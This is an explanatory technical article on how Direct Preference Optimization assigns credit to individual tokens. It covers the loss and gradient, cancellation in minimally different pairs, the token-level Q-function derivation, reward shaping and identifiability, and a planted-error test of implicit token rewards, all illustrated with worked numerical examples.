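# Token-Level Credit Assignment and Minimally Different Preference Pairs

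## How one label for a whole response becomes a training signal for every token

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. A person or another model has judged the chosen response better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first fits a separate reward model to the comparisons and then trains the language model to score well under it. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, they found DPO at least as effective as RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering in dialogue.

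The judgement in a preference pair covers a whole response, but a language model produces a response in small pieces. These pieces are tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. At each step the model takes the prompt and everything it has written so far, computes a raw score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each in its own context. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum:

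$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $y_t$ is the response's $t$-th token, and $y_{<t}$ denotes the response tokens before it. The model is $\pi$, for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for whatever picks the actions.

### The loss

DPO uses two copies of the model: the policy, which training changes, and the reference model, which stays frozen as the baseline for measuring those changes. Rafailov and colleagues normally used the fine-tuned model that had written the responses as the reference. When they had no access to that model, they made a stand-in by training a model on the chosen responses.

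The derivation starts from the goal of RLHF, which is to earn a high reward $r(x,y)$ without straying too far from the reference model. A constant, beta, sets the price of straying. This problem has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

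$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over all possible responses, but it depends only on the prompt. The standard Bradley–Terry model of preferences makes the chance that one response beats another depend only on the difference between their rewards, so $Z(x)$ drops out. What remains is a loss that needs no reward model. Writing $y^w$ for the chosen response, $y^l$ for the rejected one and $\sigma$ for the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, the loss for one pair is

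$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\,\bigl[\Delta(y^w) - \Delta(y^l)\bigr], \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\Delta(y)$ is the distance training has moved the log-probability of a response $y$ from its value under the reference model, and $m$ is the margin. Because each log-probability is a sum over tokens, so is the margin:

$$m = \sum_{t} \beta\,\ell^w_t - \sum_{t} \beta\,\ell^l_t$$

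Here $\ell_t$ is the log-ratio of the $t$-th token: divide the probability that the policy gives the token by the one that the reference model gives it in the same context, and take the logarithm. Each term $\beta\,\ell_t$ is the implicit reward of one token. The original derivation treats the whole response as a single action. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives the same loss by treating every token as an action, so the trained model can be interpreted as a Q-function, an estimate of the reward still to come after each token.

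Suppose a notice in the prompt says that a committee will meet on Thursday at noon in the reading room, and the user asks when the meeting is. The chosen answer is "The meeting is on Thursday at noon." The rejected answer is "The meeting is on Tuesday at noon." Each answer has eight tokens if we count each word and the full stop as one token. Let beta be 0.1, the default in Rafailov et al. (2023).

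At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0, and the margin is 0, whatever probability the model assigns to either weekday. The loss for every pair in the dataset, good or bad, is therefore $-\log \sigma(0) = \ln 2$, about 0.693.

### One coefficient for every token

Training moves the parameters $\theta$ in the direction that lowers the loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is $-\sigma(-m)$, and the chain rule does the rest:

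$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^w_t \mid x, y^w_{<t}) - \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^l_t \mid x, y^l_{<t})\right]$$

The factor in front, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, does not depend on $t$, so each pair has a single value that multiplies every token's term in both responses, with a plus sign for chosen tokens and a minus sign for rejected ones. In the weekday example, it starts at 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Every token in the chosen answer gets a coefficient of +0.05, including "Thursday", "meeting", "noon" and the full stop. All eight tokens in the rejected answer get −0.05.

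The coefficient changes during training, but always for the whole pair at once. It rises towards beta when the policy ranks the pair the wrong way round and falls towards 0 as the margin in favour of the chosen response grows. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the coefficient and just raised the log-probability of chosen responses and lowered that of rejected ones, the model's summaries of forum posts degenerated into repetitions of the word "when".

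The coefficient can also shrink slowly, at a rate that depends on beta. If the reference model gives "Thursday" a probability of 0.5 and "Tuesday" 0.3, and training moves these to 0.8 and 0.1 without changing the later tokens, then with beta at 0.1 the implicit reward is 0.1 × ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.047 for "Thursday" and 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3) = −0.110 for "Tuesday". The margin is 0.157, and the loss has fallen only to 0.618. The coefficient has gone from 0.05 to 0.046, so the update is weighted almost as heavily as at the start, although the correct day is already eight times as likely as the wrong one. For the coefficient to halve from its starting value, with the weekday carrying the whole margin, the odds of "Thursday" against "Tuesday" would have to grow 59,049-fold. With beta at 0.5, the value used for summarisation in the same paper, a ninefold increase would be enough.

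In this sense, a smaller beta allows larger departures from the reference model, which can hurt performance. In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model at seven values of beta with the learning rate fixed. Ordinary DPO had its best average score across 11 benchmarks at a beta near 0.02, and it lost almost all of its performance at 0.002.

### Equal coefficients, unequal updates

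DPO changes token probabilities by different amounts because the coefficient multiplies a gradient that differs from token to token. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (Saini, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes DPO as uniform but notes that a token's contribution still depends on the text before it and on parameters that all tokens share.

Part of the difference has a simple formula. If the model gives the actual token a probability $p$, the gradient of $\log p$ is $1-p$ on that token's logit and minus the probability of each other token on theirs. Adding up the absolute values gives $2(1-p)$, as Dutulescu and colleagues show. A token with a probability of 0.99 has a gradient of size 0.02, and a token with a probability of 0.05 has one of size 1.9, or 95 times as large. The second half of a common phrase barely registers, while an unexpected name or number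 registers strongly. (The formula covers only the logits. How far the parameters move also depends on the context and on how the network arrives at its scores.)

Training therefore already pushes some tokens harder than others without any special method, but the size of the push depends on how improbable the token is, which is a poor guide to whether it is a mistake. An unusual word in a rejected response gets a large downward push whether it is the mistake or the best part of the answer. A mistake predicted with high probability gets a small push at first. The push grows as the token's probability falls, since $2(1-p)$ approaches 2, and only the shared coefficient eventually limits it.

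### What cancels when the answers share a beginning

In the weekday pair, both answers open with the four tokens "The meeting is on". Each token has the same context in both answers, so the model assigns it the same probability and its gradient is the same vector. The update multiplies one copy of the gradient by +0.05 and the other by −0.05, so they cancel exactly. They also cancel at every later training step, because the two coefficients always have equal size and opposite signs. The tokens' implicit rewards cancel in the margin too.

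At the fifth position, the tokens differ but the context is still the same. Subtracting the gradient for "Tuesday" from the gradient for "Thursday" removes everything the two have in common, including the terms for every other word in the vocabulary. This leaves a push of +0.05 on the logit of "Thursday" and −0.05 on the logit of "Tuesday". Anyone designing a training signal for this pair by hand would probably choose the same one.

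After that, the two answers have the same tokens again ("at noon."), but the gradients from these tokens do not cancel in general. The tokens follow "Thursday" in one answer and "Tuesday" in the other, so the model's internal state differs and it can assign them different probabilities. If "at" has a probability of 0.9 after "Thursday" and 0.8 after "Tuesday", its gradients on the logits have sizes 0.2 and 0.4, and they apply to different contexts.

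| Tokens | Context in the two answers | What remains of the update at the start |
|---|---|---|
| "The meeting is on" | identical | nothing |
| "Thursday" / "Tuesday" | identical | +0.05 on the logit of "Thursday", −0.05 on that of "Tuesday" |
| "at noon." | different | a push up after "Thursday" and a push down after "Tuesday", which cancel only in part |

The leftover in the last row makes the model less likely to write "at noon" after "Tuesday", although nobody objected to "at noon". This hardly matters in an eight-token answer, but it can in a long one. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) worked through this decomposition for models that extract structured records from text, where a correct and an incorrect record may differ in a single label and share all their brackets and field names. After the first difference, much of the update can land on punctuation and formatting, which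 they call gradient dilution. They also see a drawback in the exact cancellation before the first difference. If the model is unreliable on one of the shared opening tokens, DPO gives it no direct help there, because the push up and the push down are equal.

The position of the difference therefore matters as much as its size. If the answers had been "Thursday at noon" and "Tuesday at noon", they would still differ in one word but have no shared beginning, and none of the words after the weekday would be guaranteed to cancel.

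### When nearly every token differs

Unlike the weekday pair, most preference data comes from drawing two responses to the same prompt separately and asking which is better. For the question about the meeting, the chosen answer might be "Thursday at noon, in the reading room." and the rejected answer "Sure! According to the notice, the committee gathers every Tuesday at 12."

These answers differ from the first token, so they have no shared beginning to cancel out. At the start of training, nine tokens get a coefficient of +0.05 and fifteen get −0.05. Two of the twenty-four tokens are weekdays. The labeller may have been reacting to the wrong day, or may have disliked "Sure!", valued the mention of the room, noticed that "every" turns one meeting into a weekly one, or preferred the shorter answer. The label fits all of these explanations equally well. "According to the notice" is a sound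 way to begin, but its tokens get the same coefficient as "Tuesday". Dutulescu and colleagues observe that a rejected response is rarely entirely wrong. It often contains valid facts, correct intermediate calculations and suitable formatting, and DPO penalises those along with the error.

The answers do have a few tokens in common: "at", "the", a comma and a full stop. Such overlap is typical. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human judgements on pairs of assistant replies, Saini and colleagues found that 69 kinds of token made up 85.9% of what the two responses in a pair shared, counting matches anywhere in the text. These tokens seem to have little to do with which response people prefer. Saini and colleagues used PairRM, an existing reward model, to rank complete and edited versions of the responses, then compared its rankings with the human labels. PairRM agreed with 67.8% of the labels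 when given complete responses, and with 61.4% when the most frequent tokens were deleted. Deleting the same number of tokens at random lowered agreement further, to 56.7%. Agreement was 51.7%, close to chance, for fragments made only of the frequent tokens, though such fragments would be hard for any reward model to judge.

In the two extraction datasets that Fodeh and colleagues used, people can identify the tokens that determine whether a record is correct, but these make up only about 20.0% and 13.4% of the average output.

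Working out which tokens are responsible for a judgement on the whole response is called the credit assignment problem, a term from reinforcement learning. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the problem in language models, measures a token's responsibility by how much the expected reward changes when a different token takes its place and the rest of the response is generated under the same conditions. Changing "Thursday" to "Tuesday" would spoil the answer, but changing "noon" to "midday" would not. The weekday pair comes close to this experiment, unlike the two separately written answers, which differ in many places at once.

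The DPO loss for each pair depends only on the margin, which is a sum over tokens, so any two ways of dividing the same total among the tokens give the same loss. Training can still produce sensible results when there are many pairs. If a word appears equally often in good and bad answers, the increases and decreases in its probability roughly cancel over thousands of examples, while a word that tends to accompany errors becomes less likely. But this averaging reinforces whatever correlates with the label, and length or tone may do so as reliably as correctness. Several reinforcement learning methods give every token the same credit, which Zhang calls a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter outputs. A growing margin also doesn't guarantee that the chosen response becomes more likely, since its probability can fall as long as that of the rejected response falls further.

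The two remedies are to use pairs whose responses differ only where one is better, and to weight some tokens more than others in the loss.

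## Deriving DPO as learning a Q-function over tokens

The original derivation of DPO treats a complete response as a single action, so the whole reward arrives at once. Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of problem a contextual bandit. The expected reward after an action is just that action's reward, so there is no credit to divide among tokens, and a single token's log-ratio has no meaning of its own.

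RLHF fits the reward model to complete responses, but then usually trains the language model with PPO (proximal policy optimization), which treats each token as a decision and estimates at each one how much reward is still to come. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues set out to remove this mismatch by deriving DPO token by token. In their derivation, each token's log-ratio corresponds to a quantity defined in reinforcement learning theory.

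### Tokens as actions

In the token-level decision process, the state $s_t = (x, y_{<t})$ is the prompt $x$ plus every response token written so far, and the action $y_t$ is the choice of the next token. Transitions are deterministic because each action adds its token to the text. A response starts from the prompt $x$ and ends in a terminal state, after which there is no more reward.

Because the text only grows, no state repeats, and only one sequence of tokens leads to any given state. The possible responses to a prompt therefore form a tree, with the prompt at the root and the complete responses at the leaves.

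Each action earns a reward $r(s_t, y_t)$, and the Bradley–Terry model now compares the two responses' sums of token rewards. This assumes no more about labellers than before. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reward for the complete response can be assigned entirely to the last token. RLHF does this in practice, apart from its penalty for straying from the reference model. The token-level model therefore still allows any response-level reward, and for the same reason it adds no information about which tokens mattered to the labeller.

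### The best policy for a given reward

The goal is the same as in RLHF, with the price of straying from the reference model now spread over the tokens:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r(s_t,y_t) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}\right]$$

The solution comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. It uses a Q-function $Q^*(s,a)$, the total that the best policy can expect after writing token $a$ in state $s$, and a value function $V^*(s)$, the same expectation before the choice of token. Both totals include the price of straying. Three equations tie them together:

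$$\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t) = \exp\left(\frac{Q^*(s_t,y_t)-V^*(s_t)}{\beta}\right)$$

$$V^*(s_t) = \beta\log\sum_{a}\exp\left(\frac{Q^*(s_t,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

$$Q^*(s_t,y_t) = r(s_t,y_t) + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t) + V^*(s_{t+1})$$

The top equation is the soft-optimal policy. It is "soft" because tokens with lower Q-values keep some probability, whereas an ordinary optimal policy would always pick the token with the highest Q-value. The middle equation sets the value so that the probabilities add up to 1. This value is a smoothed maximum of the Q-values over the available tokens.

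The bottom equation is the Bellman equation. In it, a token's Q-value is the sum of the token's own reward, a reference term, and the value of the state the token leads to. The reference term penalizes tokens that are improbable under the reference model. The value of a terminal state is 0.

Putting the Bellman equation into the value equation, and repeating this all the way to the leaves, gives a more readable form:

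$$V^*(s) = \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\exp\left(\frac{\text{reward still to come}}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The value of an unfinished response is a kind of average over the ways the reference model might finish it, weighted towards the endings with higher reward.

### A tree with two tokens

Suppose the vocabulary is A and B, every response has exactly two tokens, beta is 1, and the reference model always gives each token a probability of 0.5. Reward comes only with the last token. The rewards are ln 4 for AA, ln 2 for AB, 0 for BA and 0 for BB, so their exponentials are 4, 2, 1 and 1.

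The calculation runs backwards from the leaves. After an opening A, the endings average (4 + 2)/2 = 3, so the value is ln 3. After an opening B, they average 1, so the value is 0. At the start, the average is (3 + 1)/2 = 2, so the value is ln 2.

The best policy opens with A with a probability of 0.5 × 3/2 = 0.75. After A, it writes A again with a probability of 2/3. After B, it keeps the reference model's 0.5. With beta at 1, the log-ratios are also the implicit token rewards:

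| Response | Reward | Probability under the best policy | Log-ratio of first token | Log-ratio of second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | ln 4 = 1.386 | 0.5 | ln 1.5 = 0.405 | ln(4/3) = 0.288 | 0.693 |
| AB | ln 2 = 0.693 | 0.25 | ln 1.5 = 0.405 | ln(2/3) = −0.405 | 0 |
| BA | 0 | 0.125 | ln 0.5 = −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |
| BB | 0 | 0.125 | ln 0.5 = −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |

Writing A as the first token earns no reward by itself, but its log-ratio is positive because A leads to better endings, so the token gets credit for a reward that comes later. In every row, the log-ratios add up to the response's reward minus the value at the start. For AA, the sum is ln 1.5 + ln(4/3) = ln 2, which equals ln 4 − ln 2.

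### From the sum of rewards to the DPO loss

The rule holds for every tree. Taking the logarithm of the soft-optimal policy and inserting the Bellman equation gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)} = r(s_t,y_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

The implicit reward of a token is its own reward plus the change in value that it brings about. Over a whole response, each intermediate state's value appears once with a plus sign, for the token that leads into the state, and once with a minus sign, for the token that leads out. These terms cancel in what mathematicians call a telescoping sum, and the value at the end is 0, so only the value at the start is left:

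$$\sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)} = \sum_t r(s_t,y_t) - V^*(x)$$

The two responses in a preference pair share a prompt, so $V^*(x)$ cancels when one sum is subtracted from the other. The difference in total reward therefore equals the margin. Substituting this difference into the Bradley–Terry model and fitting the policy to the labels gives the DPO loss. *2D-DPO* (2024), a method that weights parts of a response unequally, repeats each of these steps before changing the loss.

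The starting value equals $\beta \log Z(x)$, the term that cancelled in the original derivation. In the tree, $Z$ is the average of 4, 2, 1 and 1, which is 2, so the starting value is $\log 2$. Blondel and colleagues prove the equality in general.

The starting values cancel only if both responses follow the same prompt and conversation history. Otherwise, the difference between them remains. If a response is cut off before its end, the value of the state at the cut remains in the sum.

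### Every language model is a Q-function for some reward

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that rewards and Q-functions correspond one to one in the token process. We can compute the Q-function from a reward by working backwards from the leaves, as in the example, and each step has only one possible result. Solving the Bellman equation for the reward recovers it from the Q-function.

Two different rewards can't share a Q-function. If two rewards differ, there is a token where they differ with no differences after it. The values after that token are the same under both rewards, so the token's Q-values must differ. This argument needs the tree structure, because a process that can return to an earlier state may have no such last difference. Earlier results of this kind for general processes relied on discounting future rewards, which RLHF typically does not do.

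Blondel and colleagues derive the same correspondence using only the chain rule of probability, and they compare how much computation each direction takes. Computing rewards from a Q-function takes a number of steps proportional to the length of the response, but computing the Q-function from rewards requires visiting every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. DPO avoids this second computation by training the logits directly.

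A language model turns logits into probabilities in the same way that the soft-optimal policy turns Q-values into probabilities. Its logits (multiplied by beta, if the model samples in the usual way) are therefore the optimal Q-function for some reward. This is true of any language model, even one with random weights, whose logits are optimal for a reward that nobody would want. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may not be "smooth or well-behaved". The labels have to steer training towards a reward that people want.

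The log-ratio is a different quantity from the logits. Zhang describes the log-ratio as a soft Q-value, but in the derivation it is an advantage: the expected future reward after writing a token minus the expected future reward before. (Strictly, this requires leaving the reference term out of the Q-value. With the term included, the difference between Q-value and value is beta times the policy's log-probability.)

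### Potential-based shaping and Theorem 1

The one-to-one link does not extend to policies. Adding the same number to every logit in one state leaves the probabilities there unchanged, but it changes the Q-function and therefore the reward.

In the tree, the Q-values after an opening A are ln 2 for another A and 0 for B. Subtracting ln 3 from both keeps the probabilities at 2/3 and 1/3 but lowers the state's value from ln 3 to 0. Solving the Bellman equation again gives a reward of ln 3 for the opening A, followed by ln(4/3) for a second A or ln(2/3) for B. The total rewards for AA and AB are still ln 4 and ln 2. The reward now comes mostly at the beginning instead of at the end, and the best policy is the same.

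This is an example of potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. A potential $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state, and the shaped reward is

$$r'(s_t,y_t) = r(s_t,y_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

In the example, the potential is ln 3 after an opening A and 0 everywhere else. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that, in general, the intermediate potentials cancel, so the change in a sequence's total reward depends only on the potentials at its start and end. If the potential is 0 in terminal states, every response to a prompt loses the same amount, $\Phi(x)$, which changes neither the best policy nor the preference probabilities. The 1999 theorem, which *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) restates, also shows that no other kind of added reward guarantees an unchanged optimal policy.

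In a tree, any redistribution of a fixed total reward is a case of shaping. Take two sets of token rewards that give every complete response the same total, and let the potential of a state be the difference between their running totals up to that state. This potential is 0 at the prompt and at every leaf, and shaping with it turns one set into the other. *RED* (2024) relies on this freedom to spread a reward model's score over the tokens of a response. Its redistributed rewards have the same optimal policy as DPO because the totals stay equivalent.

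Theorem 1 of the 2024 paper extends a result from the 2023 paper about complete responses to token rewards. In the 2023 paper, Rafailov and colleagues counted two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and proved that every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the DPO form, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Theorem 1 widens the classes to rewards that differ by shaping, and shows that every class of token rewards that fits the Bradley–Terry model contains the implicit token rewards of some policy. By the equation for a token's implicit reward, these are the original rewards shaped with $V^*$ as the potential.

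DPO can therefore represent the best policy for any token reward, whether the reward comes with every token or only at the end. The theorem also implies that, in every state, the average of $\exp(\text{implicit reward}/\beta)$ over the reference model's next tokens is exactly 1. If some tokens at a position have positive implicit rewards, others must have negative ones.

### An advantage is not the labeller's reason

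*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, says the token-level reading makes credit assignment "explicit and tractable". Zhang suggests that credit assignment may be a "free" byproduct of training on preferences. There is a good case for this at the exact optimum, since an advantage is a reasonable definition of credit, but the advantage doesn't measure what the labeller liked or disliked.

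The B in AB has a reward of ln 2 and completes the second-best response in the tree, but its log-ratio is −0.405 because a second A would have been better. The last B in BB completes a response tied for worst, yet its log-ratio is 0 because no better token was available after the first B.

The credit also depends on the reference model, even when the four rewards and the labeller's judgement stay the same. If the reference model gives A a probability of only 0.1 after an opening A, the value after the opening A falls to ln 2.2 and the value at the start falls to ln 1.6. The opening A's log-ratio then drops from 0.405 to 0.318, while the second A's rises from 0.288 to 0.598.

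The same could happen with the question about the meeting. Suppose the labeller cares only about the weekday, and the reference model usually gives the right day after "According to the notice" but often gets it wrong after "Sure!". At the optimum, "According to the notice" then gets positive credit and "Sure!" negative credit. This credit helps the model produce correct answers, but anyone who reads the log-ratios as an explanation of the label would wrongly conclude that the labeller dislikes "Sure!".

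Labellers may judge behaviour by its regret, meaning how far each decision falls short of the best available one, rather than by its summed reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue for this view in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. In one of their examples, two short stretches of behaviour both earn −2, but one is optimal and the other has a regret of 4. A model based on summed reward predicts indifference, but most people would probably prefer the optimal one.

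Knox and colleagues show that the two accounts make the same predictions if transitions are deterministic and both sequences start in the same state and end in terminal states. Preference pairs of complete responses to one prompt meet these conditions, so their labels can't show which account is right. The accounts differ for unfinished responses. The sum of log-ratios then includes the value of the state where the text stops, which fits a labeller who considers how well the response is likely to go from there, but not one who counts only the reward so far.

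### What comparisons leave undetermined

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much a labeller's choices could reveal with unlimited data in endless processes with discounted rewards. Even if the labeller follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, comparisons of whole sequences determine the reward only up to potential-based shaping, and they reveal nothing about steps that can never occur. The running-difference argument leads to the same limit in the token tree, so no number of labels on complete responses could show whether AA's ln 4 came at the end or mostly at the beginning.

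Comparisons among all possible responses would determine the log-ratios and the advantages, even though they would leave the token rewards ambiguous. The comparisons would fix the responses' total rewards up to a constant for each prompt. Those totals determine the best policy's probability for every response, and therefore for every token.

Using the advantage to measure credit is a convention. *Se-DPO* (2026), which weights the loss by token credit, acknowledges that other decompositions are possible and adopts the DPO log-ratio as its "canonical" one. A method called SCAR instead uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. As Zhang explains, this is the only way to divide a reward so that the shares add up to the total, equal contributors get equal shares, and those that contribute nothing get nothing.

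Comparing fragments of responses could in principle determine the token rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of arbitrary fragments, down to single steps, determine the reward of every possible step. In the tree, a labeller might compare the unfinished responses "A" and "B". If all reward comes at the end, both have earned 0 and the labeller is indifferent. If A earns ln 3 and B earns 0, the labeller chooses A three times out of four. But this only works if labellers judge fragments by the reward earned so far. A labeller who judges each response's prospects would choose A three times out of four in both cases, because shaping does not change advantages.

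Real datasets are finite, and they leave even the policy open. Suppose the only comparison in the data is between AA and BA, and labellers choose AA four times out of five, as the rewards in the tree predict. DPO then needs a margin of ln 4. Many policies have it, including these:

| Policy | Probability of A first | Probability of A after A | Probability of A after B | Probability of AB | Probability of BB |
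|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy for the true reward | 0.75 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| All credit on the first token | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| All credit on the second token | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

All of these policies have the same loss, but they differ in how likely they are to produce responses that nobody compared. The policy in the bottom row is four times as likely to produce BB as AB, although AB has the higher reward. Adding a comparison between AB and BB would rule out that policy.

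A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens and a response has hundreds, so a dataset of preference pairs covers almost none of the tree of possible responses. Many policies have a low loss on that dataset, and which one training produces depends on how the network generalises from the responses in it.

### What training can miss

Theorem 1 is about what some policy can represent. It assumes that the policy can give every token any probability in every state, as a table with a separate entry for each state and token could. A real network can't do this because it shares parameters across states.

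Blondel and colleagues point out that the logits must therefore capture both the immediate reward and the value of every possible future, using only the text so far. Small errors can add up over a long response. They show that the KL divergence between the ideal distribution over responses and the network's is at most $2T$ times the largest error in any logit, where $T$ is the maximum length. With beta at 1, a maximum length of 500 tokens and errors of at most 0.01, the bound is 10, which is too loose to guarantee much, though the real divergence may be far smaller.

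*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) examines what DPO does when the network cannot express the true reward. DPO then fits the expressible reward that best matches the labellers' preference probabilities, weighting each comparison by how often it appears in the data. The mix of pairs can therefore change the result even if every label is correct.

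The example has three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter, and raising it makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. Most of the data compare the first response with the third. DPO raises the parameter to get that comparison right, which lowers the probability of the second response, the best one, and the average reward falls below its starting point. This happens even with unlimited, correctly generated preferences, though the proof requires a large beta and the policy is far simpler than any language model. In language models too, the choice of which pairs to collect can affect responses that appear in few of them.

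Experiments with real models also show that implicit rewards can depend on features of a response that don't affect its true reward. By the telescoping sum, if two responses to the same prompt have the same true reward, their implicit rewards have equal sums at the optimum, however different their wording. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested how well trained models cope with changes in wording. They trained two versions of each of six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. One version scored responses by the DPO log-ratio, and the other by a small added layer applied to the model's internal representation of the whole response.

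The log-ratio version was less robust to paraphrased or translated test responses. Razin and colleagues attribute this to its heavier reliance on specific tokens. In their analysis, raising the implicit reward of one response can leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged or lower it. On new data from mathematics and code, the log-ratio version did as well as the other or better. The test covers the ranking of whole responses, so it gives only indirect evidence about credit for single tokens.

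In a second experiment in the same paper, a model learned to rank responses correctly but not to write them. The prompts described graphs, and the correct responses were Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point once and return to the start. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the log-ratio ranked 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly but did not produce a single valid route. This is compatible with the theory, because a correct response can gain a large enough margin while its probability grows only by a fixed factor. If the reference model almost never writes a correct route, the trained model may not either. The policy in the derivation is optimal only relative to its reference model and beta.

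Rafailov and colleagues write that the training data determine how close the learned advantage comes to the true one. The examples examined so far are mixed. When Rafailov and colleagues inserted errors into summaries, the implicit rewards of a DPO-trained model identified the erroneous words, but in a pair of responses shown in *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025), DPO was imprecise about the tokens that mattered most.

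## Reading token rewards off a trained model and testing them

Anyone with a DPO-trained model and its reference model can calculate the implicit reward of every token in any response, including responses that neither model wrote. Experiments are needed to tell whether these rewards identify the tokens that make a response better or worse. One such experiment is to insert a known error into a response and check whether the rewards show where it is.

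### The calculation

Both models receive the prompt followed by the complete response, and each assigns a probability to every response token. A token's reward is beta times the log-ratio of its two probabilities. If a word or number consists of several tokens, its reward is the sum of theirs.

The reference model has to be the frozen copy from training, with the same prompt format, because otherwise the log-ratios also reflect other differences between the two models. Two checks catch most mistakes. The token rewards should add up to the reward of the whole response, and they should all be 0 for an untrained policy.

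Then repeat the calculation for a copy of the response that contains an error. For the question about the meeting, with beta at 0.1, the result might look like this:

| Token | Reference probability | Policy probability | Token reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "on", in both copies | 0.75 | 0.70 | −0.007 |
| "Thursday" | 0.50 | 0.80 | +0.047 |
| "Tuesday" | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.110 |
| "at", after "Thursday" | 0.90 | 0.92 | +0.002 |
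| "at", after "Tuesday" | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.029 |

The rewards can differ only from the error onwards. Here, "at" has a lower reward after "Tuesday", although "at" is not a mistake. *Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation* (2025) raises this problem for computer programs. If only one line of a function is wrong, DPO still pushes the correct lines towards negative rewards, and it takes a large dataset to make up for this.

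The reference model also sets an upper limit on each token's reward. No probability can exceed 1, so the reward can't exceed $-\beta \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}$. Negative rewards have no such limit. With beta at 0.1, the maximum is 0.069 for a token with a reference probability of 0.5, but only 0.001 for one at 0.99. A correct number that the reference model finds almost certain given the preceding calculation therefore gets almost no positive reward, however much the answer depends on it. This fits the interpretation of the log-ratio as an advantage, but someone looking for the "important" tokens may conclude that the model has missed one.

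Zero is not a neutral reward either. Rafailov and colleagues show that the average implicit reward over the reference model's own next tokens is minus beta times the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model. This average is below 0 wherever training has changed the probabilities, so a good token can easily have a negative reward. Ranking the tokens within a response is therefore safer than interpreting the signs of their rewards.

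### A scored version of the test

Colouring the tokens of a few responses by their rewards can't show how often the rewards locate errors. To measure that, one could take a few hundred correct responses, introduce one factual error into each, and rank the tokens in each altered response from lowest reward to highest. If the method works, the wrong token should usually rank first or close to it.

If the rewards are unrelated to the error, the planted token is equally likely to have any rank. In a response of $n$ tokens, it has the lowest reward with probability $1/n$, is among the lowest $k$ with probability $k/n$, and has an average rank of $(n+1)/2$. By chance, then, the planted token in an eight-token answer has the lowest reward 12.5% of the time and an average rank of 4.5. In a 40-token summary, it has the lowest reward 2.5% of the time and an average rank of 20.5.

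Converting each rank to $(\text{rank}-1)/(n-1)$ makes responses of different lengths comparable. The converted rank runs from 0 for the lowest reward to 1 for the highest and averages 0.5 by chance. Over 200 responses, the standard error of that average is about 0.02, so a result of 0.45 would be unlikely by chance. The chance level is different for errors that span several tokens. If the score is the lowest rank among three planted tokens in a 40-token summary, it averages about 10 by chance.

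Beating chance is a weak test, though, because planted errors tend to be improbable, and a model never trained on preference pairs might assign them probabilities low enough to locate them. The test should therefore also rank tokens by the reference model's probabilities. If that ranking locates the errors equally well, preference training has not improved the ability to find them.

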